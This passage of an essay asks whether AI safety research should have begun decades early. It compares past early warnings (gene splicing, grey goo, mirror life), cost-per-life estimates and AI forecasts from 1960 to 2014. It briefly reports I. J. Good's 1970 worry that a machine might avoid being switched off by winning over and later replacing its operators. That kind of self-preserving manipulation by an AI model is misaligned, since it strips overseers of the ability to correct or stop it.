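The Asilomar conference provides little evidence about preparing decades ahead, because nobody there was doing so. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, knew of no one who had predicted the new method. He recalled that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Grace looked for signs that they had prepared for a risk at least 15 years away and found none.

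Biologists went from the first worrying experiment to a set of rules in less than three years, without decades of preparation, which gives some support to people who wanted to postpone AI safety research. But the biologists already knew how to work with dangerous organisms, even if many of them did it badly. Most of the rules extended familiar methods, such as protective equipment and sealed rooms. The field was also small, and a single public body paid for most of the research. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about catastrophic risks, suspects that competition and commercial pressure would make such an agreement harder today.

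Nobody knows whether the rules would have prevented a real disaster. Grace imagines a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the chance of an escape. The procedures would halve the harm from organisms that cause stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. Similarly, an AI safety measure that catches half of all failures would make a chatbot noticeably better but give very little protection against a system whose first serious failure was fatal.

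The organisers also noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, said he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

### Drexler's self-copying machines

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about building things atom by atom with machines the size of large molecules. He warned that if some of these machines could copy themselves, they might escape and turn the living world into more copies, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". That same year he helped found the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology.

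The institute held a workshop in 1999 and then published guidelines for developers. Under these guidelines, nobody should build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, and any self-copying machine should depend on a fuel or ingredient not found in nature. By then nanotechnology had become a respectable subject, and the American government soon began a large research programme. Most of the money went to new materials, chemistry and electronics, where there were no self-copying machines for the guidelines to cover.

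In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the field and found no evidence that self-copying machines were on the way. They were more concerned about the health effects of very small particles, which factories were already making. That year Drexler himself argued, in a paper with Chris Phoenix, that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines, so an accidental runaway was unlikely. Forty years after the book appeared, nobody has built the machines it warned about.

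This is a good example of what Toby Ord calls nearsightedness. Drexler foresaw the importance of working at very small scales, but the guidelines were for a design that developers neither had nor needed. They took little effort to produce, since a few people at a non-profit wrote them. The publicity did more damage. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, accused Drexler in 2003 of frightening children, and Drexler later regretted using the phrase "grey goo". Robin Hanson's worry about crying wolf fits this case well.

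It is harder to say whether the effort was wasted. Drexler later worked on AI safety at Oxford, and brought some of his experience of thinking about future technologies to that work. But one person's career is weak evidence, and he might have moved into AI even if he had never written guidelines for nanotechnology.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but biologists fear that immune systems and natural predators would fail to stop mirror bacteria, which could then spread around the world and kill people, animals and plants.

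The first warning about mirror life came in 1992, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, but governments still funded the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) reports that in 2019 America's National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to build mirror cells. The European Union and China also supported work on mirror life.

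A much more effective warning came in December 2024. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed they were safe. Its 38 authors included researchers who had hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They changed their minds after a detailed analysis, which they published as a 300-page technical report. They thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away.

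Adamala and colleagues also concluded that making mirror bacteria depend on artificial ingredients would not be enough, because the bacteria might evolve to survive without them, or somebody might remove the safeguard on purpose. Similar precautions had appealed to people worried about the two earlier technologies. After Asilomar, biologists developed bacteria that were supposed to be unable to survive outside the laboratory, but these proved hardier than expected. Drexler's institute had wanted machines to depend on artificial ingredients.

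The response was quick. In 2025 two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against such research after a meeting at Asilomar that February. Several American funders have said they will not pay for it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The US National Academies held a workshop on the science and how to govern it. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing.

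In a July 2026 RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue against waiting for the danger to become clearer. They expect few reliable early signs, and by the first successful experiment it might already be too late to contain the danger. They recommend that the United States start now on anything that takes a long time, such as laws and treaties. A United Nations University brief likewise calls for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible.

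The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers think it is imprudent to raise an alarm and call for a halt so long before anyone has shown that mirror organisms are feasible or dangerous. People made much the same objection to AI safety research in 2014. The scientists who warned about mirror life thought the organisms could be 10 to 30 years away, which is not very different from the estimates in the AI surveys. Several major institutions treated a delay of that length as a reason to start work on the risk.

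Biologists had two advantages, however. They could explain in some detail how mirror bacteria might cause harm, and hardly anyone stood to lose much by giving them up. Adamala and colleagues saw few benefits in making the organisms, and wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs. AGI, by contrast, would be worth a great deal to whoever built it. Berg told Grace that scientists who are worried about their research should find common cause with the public before commercial interests get involved. Biologists had time to do this with mirror life, but by 2014 Google and Facebook were already spending heavily on AI.

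It is too early to call this caution a success. Scientists have given up a project that none of them could have completed yet, which is easier than giving up one that works. Decisions about research that is useful in itself are harder. Ireland reports that an international group of experts warned at the end of 2025 that progress on ordinary synthetic cells and on mirror molecules might together provide a way to create mirror life. If so, preventing mirror life may eventually mean restricting work that many biologists value.

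### Lead times and false alarms

| Technology | First concern | When the danger became real | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1933–34 | 1945 | Secret patent in 1934, secrecy campaign in 1939–40 | The first pact failed; later secrecy may have slowed Germany |
| Gene splicing | 1972 | The feared accidents never happened | Pause in 1974, safety rules in 1975 | Everyone complied; laboratories became safer |
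| Self-copying nanomachines | 1986 | Not by 2026 | Voluntary guidelines from about 2000 | Nobody has built the machines |
| Mirror life | 1992, with a full analysis in 2024 | Not yet; 10 to 30 years away, by the 2024 authors' estimate | Calls for a ban, refusals to fund it | Known attempts have stopped |

In three of these cases, people achieved little until a discovery or a detailed study made the danger specific: the discovery of fission for Szilard, an easier laboratory method for Berg, and the technical report for mirror life. The most useful steps then took between a few weeks and two years. This may be only weak evidence for waiting, because all of these steps were forms of restraint, such as not publishing or not funding something. People who trust each other can agree to stop within months, but inventing a way to control a new kind of machine may take much longer, and nobody in these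 cases had to do anything like it.

Restraint can come too late if preparation starts only when the danger appears. Szilard had designed his pact by 1935, but he had no signatures when fission was discovered, and his cable reached Paris about two weeks after the French had published their first result. He probably could not have collected signatures earlier, since nobody in 1935 had a good reason to join. He might have come closer to an agreement with a few more allies whom the French knew and trusted.

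Two of the four warnings have so far been false alarms, and the precautions they prompted did little harm. The gene-splicing pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and the nanotechnology guidelines restricted machines that did not exist. The wartime secrecy did more harm, because it kept useful results from allies and grew into institutions that nobody dismantled. Precautions that do little harm and are easy to undo are therefore a better response to an uncertain danger than permanent ones.

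### The cases people remember

Four cases are too few to show how often early warnings are right, and they aren't a random sample. People remember Szilard because the bomb was later built. Wellerstein, in his interview with Grace, wondered whether a visionary might be just "a crank who later turns out to be correct". Popular histories add to this bias by leaving out Szilard's mistakes, which makes his patent look far more prophetic than it was.

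Suppose scientists issue 100 early warnings about new technologies, and 10 turn out to be right. If historians remember all 10 but only 9 of the 90 false alarms, they will know of 19 warnings. Early warnings will then seem to have been right more than half the time, when only 10% were.

The same thing happens with attempts at caution. Grace points out that the actions she studied at Asilomar were likely to look effective, because people had picked them out afterwards as important. A similar attempt to settle disputes over stem-cell research apparently failed, and fewer people hold it up as a model. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two such events, with several other contenders, though its author began by thinking there had been only one. AI Impacts has collected early efforts to deal with future risks, but so far it has assessed only how closely each resembles the AI case,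 not whether it worked.

Selection can also hide successes, because nobody can count the dangers averted when someone quietly gave up a project. If physicists had kept the French result secret and nobody had ever built a bomb, few people today would have heard of Szilard's campaign, and those who had might think he had worried about nothing.

Grace's studies are more convincing than most historical comparisons because they report that Szilard's patent achieved nothing and that the danger discussed at Asilomar hardly existed, even though MIRI, which published them, had an obvious interest in showing that early action works. A better test would choose cases when the warnings are issued, before anyone knows the outcomes. Mirror life is one such case, but its estimated timeline runs to about 2054. Even if no mirror organism exists by then, it may be hard to tell whether the warning worked or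 the organisms were too difficult to make.

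## How much early research was worth its cost?

People in 2014 argued mostly about whether safety research should start, but funders also have to decide how much of it to pay for. The first few researchers in a field can choose the most promising problems, and later researchers have to work on what is left. Funding ten researchers could therefore have been right even if funding ten thousand would have been wrong.

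### An illustrative sum

This example uses invented numbers to show how such a calculation works. Suppose donors spend $10 million a year for 20 years, or $200 million in all. Assume a 10% chance that AGI arrives in that time and a 5% chance that it then kills everyone, which the research lowers to 4.95%. The research then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing human extinction (10% of 0.05%). With 8 billion lives at stake, it saves 400,000 lives on average, at a cost of $500 each.

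For comparison, Thorstad cites a 2021 GiveWell estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. The calculation for safety research includes only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on valuing future generations. It also leaves out any benefit if AGI arrives after the 20 years. A 3% discount rate would less than double the cost.

| Assumption changed | Cost per life saved |
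|---|---|
| None | $500 |
| 40% chance of AGI within 20 years | $125 |
| 5% chance of AGI within 20 years | $1,000 |
| 0.1% chance of AGI within 20 years | $50,000 |
| Research a hundred times less effective | $50,000 |
| 0.1% chance of AGI, and research a hundred times less effective | $5 million |
| Ng's one-in-10-million chance of extinction from AI | $25 million |

Surveys before 2015 put the chance of AGI within 20 years at roughly 5% to 40%, depending on how sceptically they are read, and across that whole range the research is more cost-effective than bed nets. A sceptic who changed only the timeline had to put that chance below 1% to reverse the comparison. The result depends just as much on the effectiveness of the research, which people knew far less about. Nobody in 2014 had evidence that could show whether it was one part in a hundred or one part in ten thousand.

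### Where to stop

Suppose that each doubling of the programme's total spending removes another 1% of the original risk, the kind of diminishing return that Cotton-Barratt assumed. The second $200 million again saves lives at $500 each. The next doubling costs $400 million and saves the same number of people, so each life costs $1,000. The three doublings after that save lives at $2,000, $4,000 and $8,000 each. A donor who could buy bed nets instead should stop once total spending reaches about $3.2 billion, or $160 million a year.

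If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $160 million a year pays for 800 researchers. Going from 5,000 researchers to 10,000 would cost $50,000 per life saved, ten times what it costs to save a life with bed nets.

Governments pay far more than charities do to save a life. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. A world government that applied this figure to everyone would keep doubling the programme until it cost more than $300 billion a year. The same assumptions about AI can therefore justify budgets that differ by a factor of 2,000, depending on what else the money would have done. The world spent about $1.75 million in 2014, far less than either budget.

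### What economists have calculated

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to find the right budget for the United States. He points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

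In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, with the danger coming about ten years from now. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. He gives no weight to future generations. He calculates that the country should then spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years.

When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the justified spending ranges from 5.9% of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if one future generation also counts. If the danger is 20 years away instead of five, the yearly share falls from 16.9% to 10.2%, because there are more years in which to spend. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. Justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because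 the risk was very low or the spending did too little to reduce it.

These percentages look much too high given the model's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth only $33,000 per person. The model seems to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of each life tenfold. With matching units, the main case would not justify any spending.

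That main case also assumes that money does very little to reduce the risk. Removing the first hundredth of the risk would cost more than $800 billion, over 4,000 times the $200 million in the illustrative calculation. In Jones's model, each of the first researchers contributes hardly more than each of the thousands who follow, so the model is a poor guide to a field of a few dozen people. In slides from August 2025, Jones called a smaller budget of about $100 billion a year straightforward to justify, but that also depends on how much risk the money would remove.

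*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, concludes that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even if the risk is as low as 1%. They compare a future with the risk to one without it, so this figure is the price of complete safety, which no research programme offers.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year American programme to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. It would cost less than $400 billion, including perhaps up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They expect it to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, which they value at $646 billion using cautious official figures. About 80% of the benefit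 would go to Americans already alive.

Shulman and Thornley also give a good reason for governments to leave distant generations out of the sum. If the loss of all future people counts in full, a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice today, which voters would not accept. An ordinary cost-benefit test limits how much a government should spend. But Shulman and Thornley support their figure of a tenth of a percentage point mainly by calling it a low bar, so their argument has the same weakness as the illustrative sum.

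In practice, governments pay much less than their own value of a life would imply. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) estimates that American spending on asteroid defence values an American life at only about $750,000. One possible reason is that deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, so each country hopes others will pay. Another is that people may not think of extinction as the sum of eight billion separate deaths. The research in the illustrative sum would easily be worth its cost even at $750,000 a life, but the budgets Jones proposes would be much harder to defend.

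### What else the money could do

The $200 million in the illustrative sum would save about 40,000 people if spent on bed nets. Spent on safety research, it would save ten times as many on average, but with a 19,999 in 20,000 chance of saving nobody from extinction. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone has a reason to choose the nets. The estimate for nets is also more reliable, because researchers can count deaths in villages with and without them, whereas the estimate of $500 per life for safety research comes from multiplying three guesses.

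By 2010, several people had asked GiveWell, which looked for charities with strong evidence behind them, about donating to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). A speaker for the institute had claimed that it saved about eight lives per dollar. Some readers replied that a rough calculation that produces such a number is probably wrong. The same suspicion should apply to an estimate of $500 per life, though less strongly, because it implies 4,000 times fewer lives saved per dollar.

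In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-director Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute's claims about its work were wrong and badly argued, that its staff might be unsuited to the task, and that its work might make a catastrophe more likely. He also rejected the argument that a small chance of the institute being right was enough to justify supporting it. Karnofsky reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, reviewed a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

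These were good reasons not to give money to that organisation in 2012. They had little to do with when AGI would arrive, and a funder who accepted them all could still have paid a few university researchers to work on the problem. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which by 2015 favoured starting safety research early.

Other critics wanted the money and attention to go to reducing the harm AI was already doing. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a 2016 article in *Nature*, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Judges were using software to predict which defendants would reoffend, and black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. Police in Chicago used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that this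 made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime.

Crawford and Calo wanted funders to invest much more in studying how AI systems affect the people subject to them. The case for this was strong because the harm had already begun, its victims were often badly off to start with, and researchers could check whether a remedy worked. A donor in 2016 could reasonably have put this research first.

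The charge that safety research distracted from existing harms is harder to support, because the article gives no evidence that it took money or people from work on those harms. Crawford and Calo complain that even researchers who rejected the idea of runaway AI supported the use of barely tested systems in hospitals and courts. Dismissing the distant danger had evidently not made those researchers more careful about the present one. Safety concerns may still have drawn public attention away from existing harms, because a newspaper that runs a story about killer robots has less room for one about bail decisions.

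Some research could also address both present problems and distant risks. Crawford and Calo describe a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications and wrongly classified those with asthma as safe to send home. The hospital had always sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely listed them as needing further care. The program fit the data without capturing what the doctors cared about, and safety researchers fear the same failure in more powerful systems. Baum recommends looking for such "co-benefits" because people who don't care about a distant catastrophe may still pay for them.

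### Could anyone tell whether it worked?

Even if AGI arrived and everyone survived, nobody could tell whether the research had reduced the risk from 5% to 4.95% or had no effect. A funder can judge the research only indirectly, by whether it predicts real failures or produces methods that developers use. In 2014 there was very little evidence of either.

The economists have the same difficulty. Danial Lashkari, an economist who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, noted that the costs of fighting COVID-19 were well defined, but that it is less clear what spending on AI safety would consist of. One commenter in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten), a forum discussion of the paper, asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar. They pointed out that many people trying to reduce the danger accuse one another of increasing it, and feared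 that a sudden $100 billion a year would do more harm than good.

If research has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, as assumed earlier, the illustrative cost rises from $500 to $2,500 per life saved, which still compares well with bed nets. If the odds are 52% to 48%, the cost is $12,500. This sensitivity to the odds is a strong reason to start small, since a few dozen people can find out which kinds of work look useful before anyone spends billions.

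### When another danger comes first

Long timelines can justify neglecting AI safety research if something else is more urgent. Buck Shlegeris made this argument in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to Stanford students in January 2020. He said people should obviously not work on AI safety if AI were 500 years away and another world-changing technology, such as running copies of human brains on computers, were 20 years away. He said the same would be true if another threat to humanity might strike within 20 years and AI was definitely not coming in the next hundred. Shlegeris worked on AI safety because he thought AGI could plausibly arrive within 50 years and before anything else that would change the world as much.

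His condition is right, but it requires both a rival danger and near-certainty that AGI is far away. There were rival dangers in 2014, because a nuclear war or a pandemic could have begun in any year, but the surveys did not support near-certainty that AGI was far away.

Suppose instead that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, as in the illustrative sum, and that another danger is certain to arrive in that time. If each has a 5% chance of killing everyone once it arrives, and research is equally good at reducing either risk, the first dollar should go to research on the other danger, where it does ten times as much good. But the returns fall as spending on that danger grows. If each doubling of either budget removes the same fraction of its risk, the best division is ten dollars for the other danger to every dollar for AI safety. AI safety should get nothing only if AGI has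 no chance of arriving within the 20 years.

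## Did the answer differ in 1960, 1985, 2005 and 2014?

Most of the figures so far describe the choice people faced in 2014, but the warnings are much older. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of them in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) starts in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine before machines replaced them. Scientists began to give warnings too around 1950. By 2014 people had been putting off safety research for more than sixty years, during which their forecasts had changed a great deal.

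The lead-time rule can be applied to each date using the earlier estimate that a research field takes 13 to 24 years to grow. That estimate is rough even for 2014, and rougher for 1960, when there were hardly any computer scientists to recruit.

### 1960

In May and June 1951, five British computer pioneers gave talks on BBC radio. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes repeated reassurances to listeners that the work would not lead to the "electronic brains" of the newspapers. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, said that a computer blindly carries out what the programmer has thought out for it.

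Alan Turing was the exception. *Mocking AI Panic*, a 2015 article, quotes him as calling the prospect of machines more intelligent than people remote but "not astronomically remote". He thought that if such machines came at all, they would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another talk, given the same year as that remark, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control at some stage. A range of a thousand years is too wide for anyone to use in deciding when to start work.

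The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a more practical warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the idea that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. A program that played draughts could already beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of learning. People might eventually understand such a machine, but too late, because it works so much faster than they do. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot step in once a machine has started, Wiener wrote, they need to be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

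Wiener thought that people's understanding of machines should keep pace with what the machines could do. This didn't require a head start of several decades, because researchers could study each new machine as it appeared. But it did require them to start before machines were nearly as intelligent as people.

In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity. He thought it important to give such machines the aim of serving people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he named this process the intelligence explosion and wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Yet he also held that human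 survival depended on building the machine early.

Good also gave dates, which appear in Muehlhauser's 2016 study of past forecasts, written for Coefficient Giving. In 1959 Good thought that a really useful artificial brain would probably arrive within a century, and if so in about 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between about 1972 and 1989. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, was 33 when he said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant AGI, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, unpredictable surroundings.

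If AGI was coming in 1979, a safety field that needed 13 to 24 years to grow had to start between 1955 and 1966. Anyone who accepted Good's estimate in 1960 therefore had almost no time to spare and could not dismiss the problem as too distant. The estimate was wrong, but they did not know that when they chose what to work on.

Others never shared the optimism. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly match people in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than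 15 hours on the subject, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

A careful outsider in 1960 had good reason to expect a long wait for AGI, but knew that some of the field's leaders expected a short one. Doing no safety work was a mistake for anyone who agreed with those leaders, and hard to defend even for someone who gave them a one-in-ten chance of being right. Two or three mathematicians could have developed Wiener's and Good's arguments and studied the draughts program. A large programme would have been a waste, because hundreds of people would have had only a few simple programs to examine, and most qualified people were needed to build computers.

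### A postponement in 1972

Good (1970) raised the issue again in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, which proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He wrote that it was "not too early" to consider these dangers even if the machines had only a small chance of arriving early, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also argued that people might not be able to switch such a machine off, because it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He therefore thought people had to pay attention to its motives.

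In June 1972, ten men, nearly all of them computer scientists, met beside Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The group listed dangers that sound modern, including "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and cut-throat international competition. As a remedy, it suggested research on programs that can understand other programs. But John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it was too early to speculate. The group concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and did not commit anyone to further work.

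Powell calls it disingenuous to claim that it was too early. McCarthy willingly speculated that AI would help people choose better policies. Donald Michie, who organised the meeting, was defending his laboratory against a British government review that threatened its funding. The agenda changed from dangers alone to dangers and benefits. Their motives are hard to prove. Someone can honestly believe that a danger is real and that nobody can do much about it yet, but this group had thought of something to do and postponed it.

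Michie, a leading AI researcher, then asked for only £4,000 for a two-year study. He also tried to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants. A banker who had attended the first meeting told him that the other members showed little support for the study.

### 1985

By 1985 the early optimism had gone. Muehlhauser found that it peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after that. The forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, and he knew of no survey between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005.

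AI was nevertheless booming as a business. Companies were buying expert systems, which apply rules written by people to a narrow task. One of them configured customers' computer orders and by 1986 was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about such products, not AGI. Senior researchers were already worried that the boom would end badly, and at a 1984 panel discussion they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn against raising expectations too high.

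The typical answer to the 1972 poll was fifty years, which puts AGI in about 2022. On that forecast, safety research had to start between 1998 and 2009, so a funder in 1985 could have waited at least 13 years. The near-term probability is harder to estimate. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". If he thought every year in that range equally likely, the chance of AGI by 1997 was only 3%. If he was unsure even of the order of magnitude, and thought 5 to 50 years as likely as 50 to 500, it was about 30%. He was partly joking, so he may have meant neither.

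People were still thinking about the danger in the 1980s. Minsky worried in 1984 that it might be hard to make AI do what people want, because people have trouble expressing what they want. Good (1986), in *Ethical machines*, suggested that a machine could work out ethical principles by analysing how people behave and talk about morals, so nobody would have to solve every philosophical problem first. This resembles the later idea of AI that learns people's values. But the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that humanity should rush into the age of intelligent machines despite the threat they posed, because a more capable civilisation would be better able to survive a deadly virus or an asteroid.

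It was much less clear what anyone should experiment on. A safety researcher who studied the most successful AI of 1985 would have learned how to check handwritten rules, which is little help with a neural network, whose rules aren't written by hand. Good had predicted in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He now looks much closer to the truth than the builders of expert systems, but nobody in 1985 could have been confident of that. A scientist who wanted to prevent a global catastrophe also had an obvious alternative in working to prevent nuclear war, since the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

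Neglect was easier to defend in 1985 than at the other three dates. A large programme or an attempt to build a field of a hundred people would clearly have been unjustified. The case for a few researchers was weaker than in 1960, because experts now expected a longer wait, but two or three people would have cost almost nothing. They could have developed Good's ideas and watched for signs that the forecasts were changing. Someone could reasonably have thought even this was a poor use of talent, though that judgment would have depended as much on there being nothing to study as on AGI being far away.

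### 2005

In 2005, experts still thought AGI was far away. The typical answer in Bainbridge's survey, and in the AI@50 vote a year later, was more than fifty years. If AGI was coming in 2056, safety research could wait until at least 2032. The case for starting earlier depended on the chance that most experts were wrong, and on the few AI@50 voters who had chosen a date within 25 years.

By then a few people were working on the problem outside ordinary computer science. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, originally aimed to build a safe superintelligent AI and only later turned to the safety problems such an AI would cause (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, 2023). Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. He did not say how much agreement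 was enough. He has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

The subject's reputation kept others away. Even Martin Rees, who took other catastrophic risks seriously, placed two prominent writers on superintelligence at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues think his scepticism was perfectly reasonable, because the ideas had no formal framework or supporting observations. University researchers could have begun to build the framework, since they already had decision theory, a mathematical theory of learning from reward, and Ng and Russell's method for inferring a person's goals.

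In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly because biologists had discussed gene splicing there in 1975. But the chairs wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while many AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

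*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report, describes a panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to shorter-term problems. But its members also agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted technical work on how likely and how dangerous an intelligence explosion would be.

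This is the best evidence that neglect had expert support, since the participants knew the field well and had discussed the question for months. But the interim report contains no dates or probabilities, and it recommends telling the public why scientists felt comfortable but does not explain why. The panel was more cautious about criminals or hostile governments using AI to make more powerful computer viruses. Horvitz and Selman knew of no cases of this, yet the panel wanted research on defences before there was any evidence of such attacks. The same reasoning could have justified research on losing control of AI.

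Not much happened after the report. A 2012 book reprinted it as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, with a commentary arguing that nobody needed to make lone appeals for help, because more and more people would get involved over time. In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Horvitz traces a long-running project to the panel, but that project studies AI's effects in general. In 2014 the two organisations doing nearly all the specialised safety research were both older than the panel. Computer scientists were working on verification for other reasons, so the panel's recommendation may have had some effect that the budgets do not show.

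Doing nothing was therefore wrong in 2005, even by the standards of sceptical experts, who soon afterwards asked for more research on a central part of the problem. Having a few researchers work on safety was justified, preferably including some at universities, where critics could have tested the early ideas more rigorously. The forecasts did not justify a large programme, and nobody had shown that hundreds of people would have useful work to do.

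### 2014

By 2014, neural networks had been improving rapidly for two years. The computing power used to train the leading systems was doubling about every six months, compared with about every two years before 2010. Researchers also had surveys that asked for probabilities, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had set out the arguments in a form that critics could examine.

For 2014, the lead-time rule gives different answers depending on which probability people planned for. The most-cited AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Planning only for that date, the field could wait until somewhere between 2026 and 2037 to start, so it had at least twelve years to spare. But the same researchers gave a 10% chance by 2024, and to be ready by then the field had to start between 2000 and 2011. Anyone who took that chance seriously in 2014 was already at least three years late.

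Useful safety work was also much easier to find in 2014 than in 1985. Researchers still had to guess what kind of machine would matter, but they now had learning systems they could train, test and watch fail. Universities and companies employed thousands of people with relevant skills, and many of them applied for safety grants in 2015.

In 2014, even someone who accepted the sceptical readings of the surveys could not defend doing no safety research, unless they had a separate reason to think the research was useless or the danger negligible. Half a dozen researchers, or even a few dozen, were too few for the field to grow in time. The case for several hundred is less clear. The illustrative calculation in the last section supported a budget for 800 researchers, but nobody could have found 800 suitable people that year. A funder could reasonably have declined to pay for a programme of that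 size in 2014, but could not reasonably have declined to pay for the training that would make one possible later.
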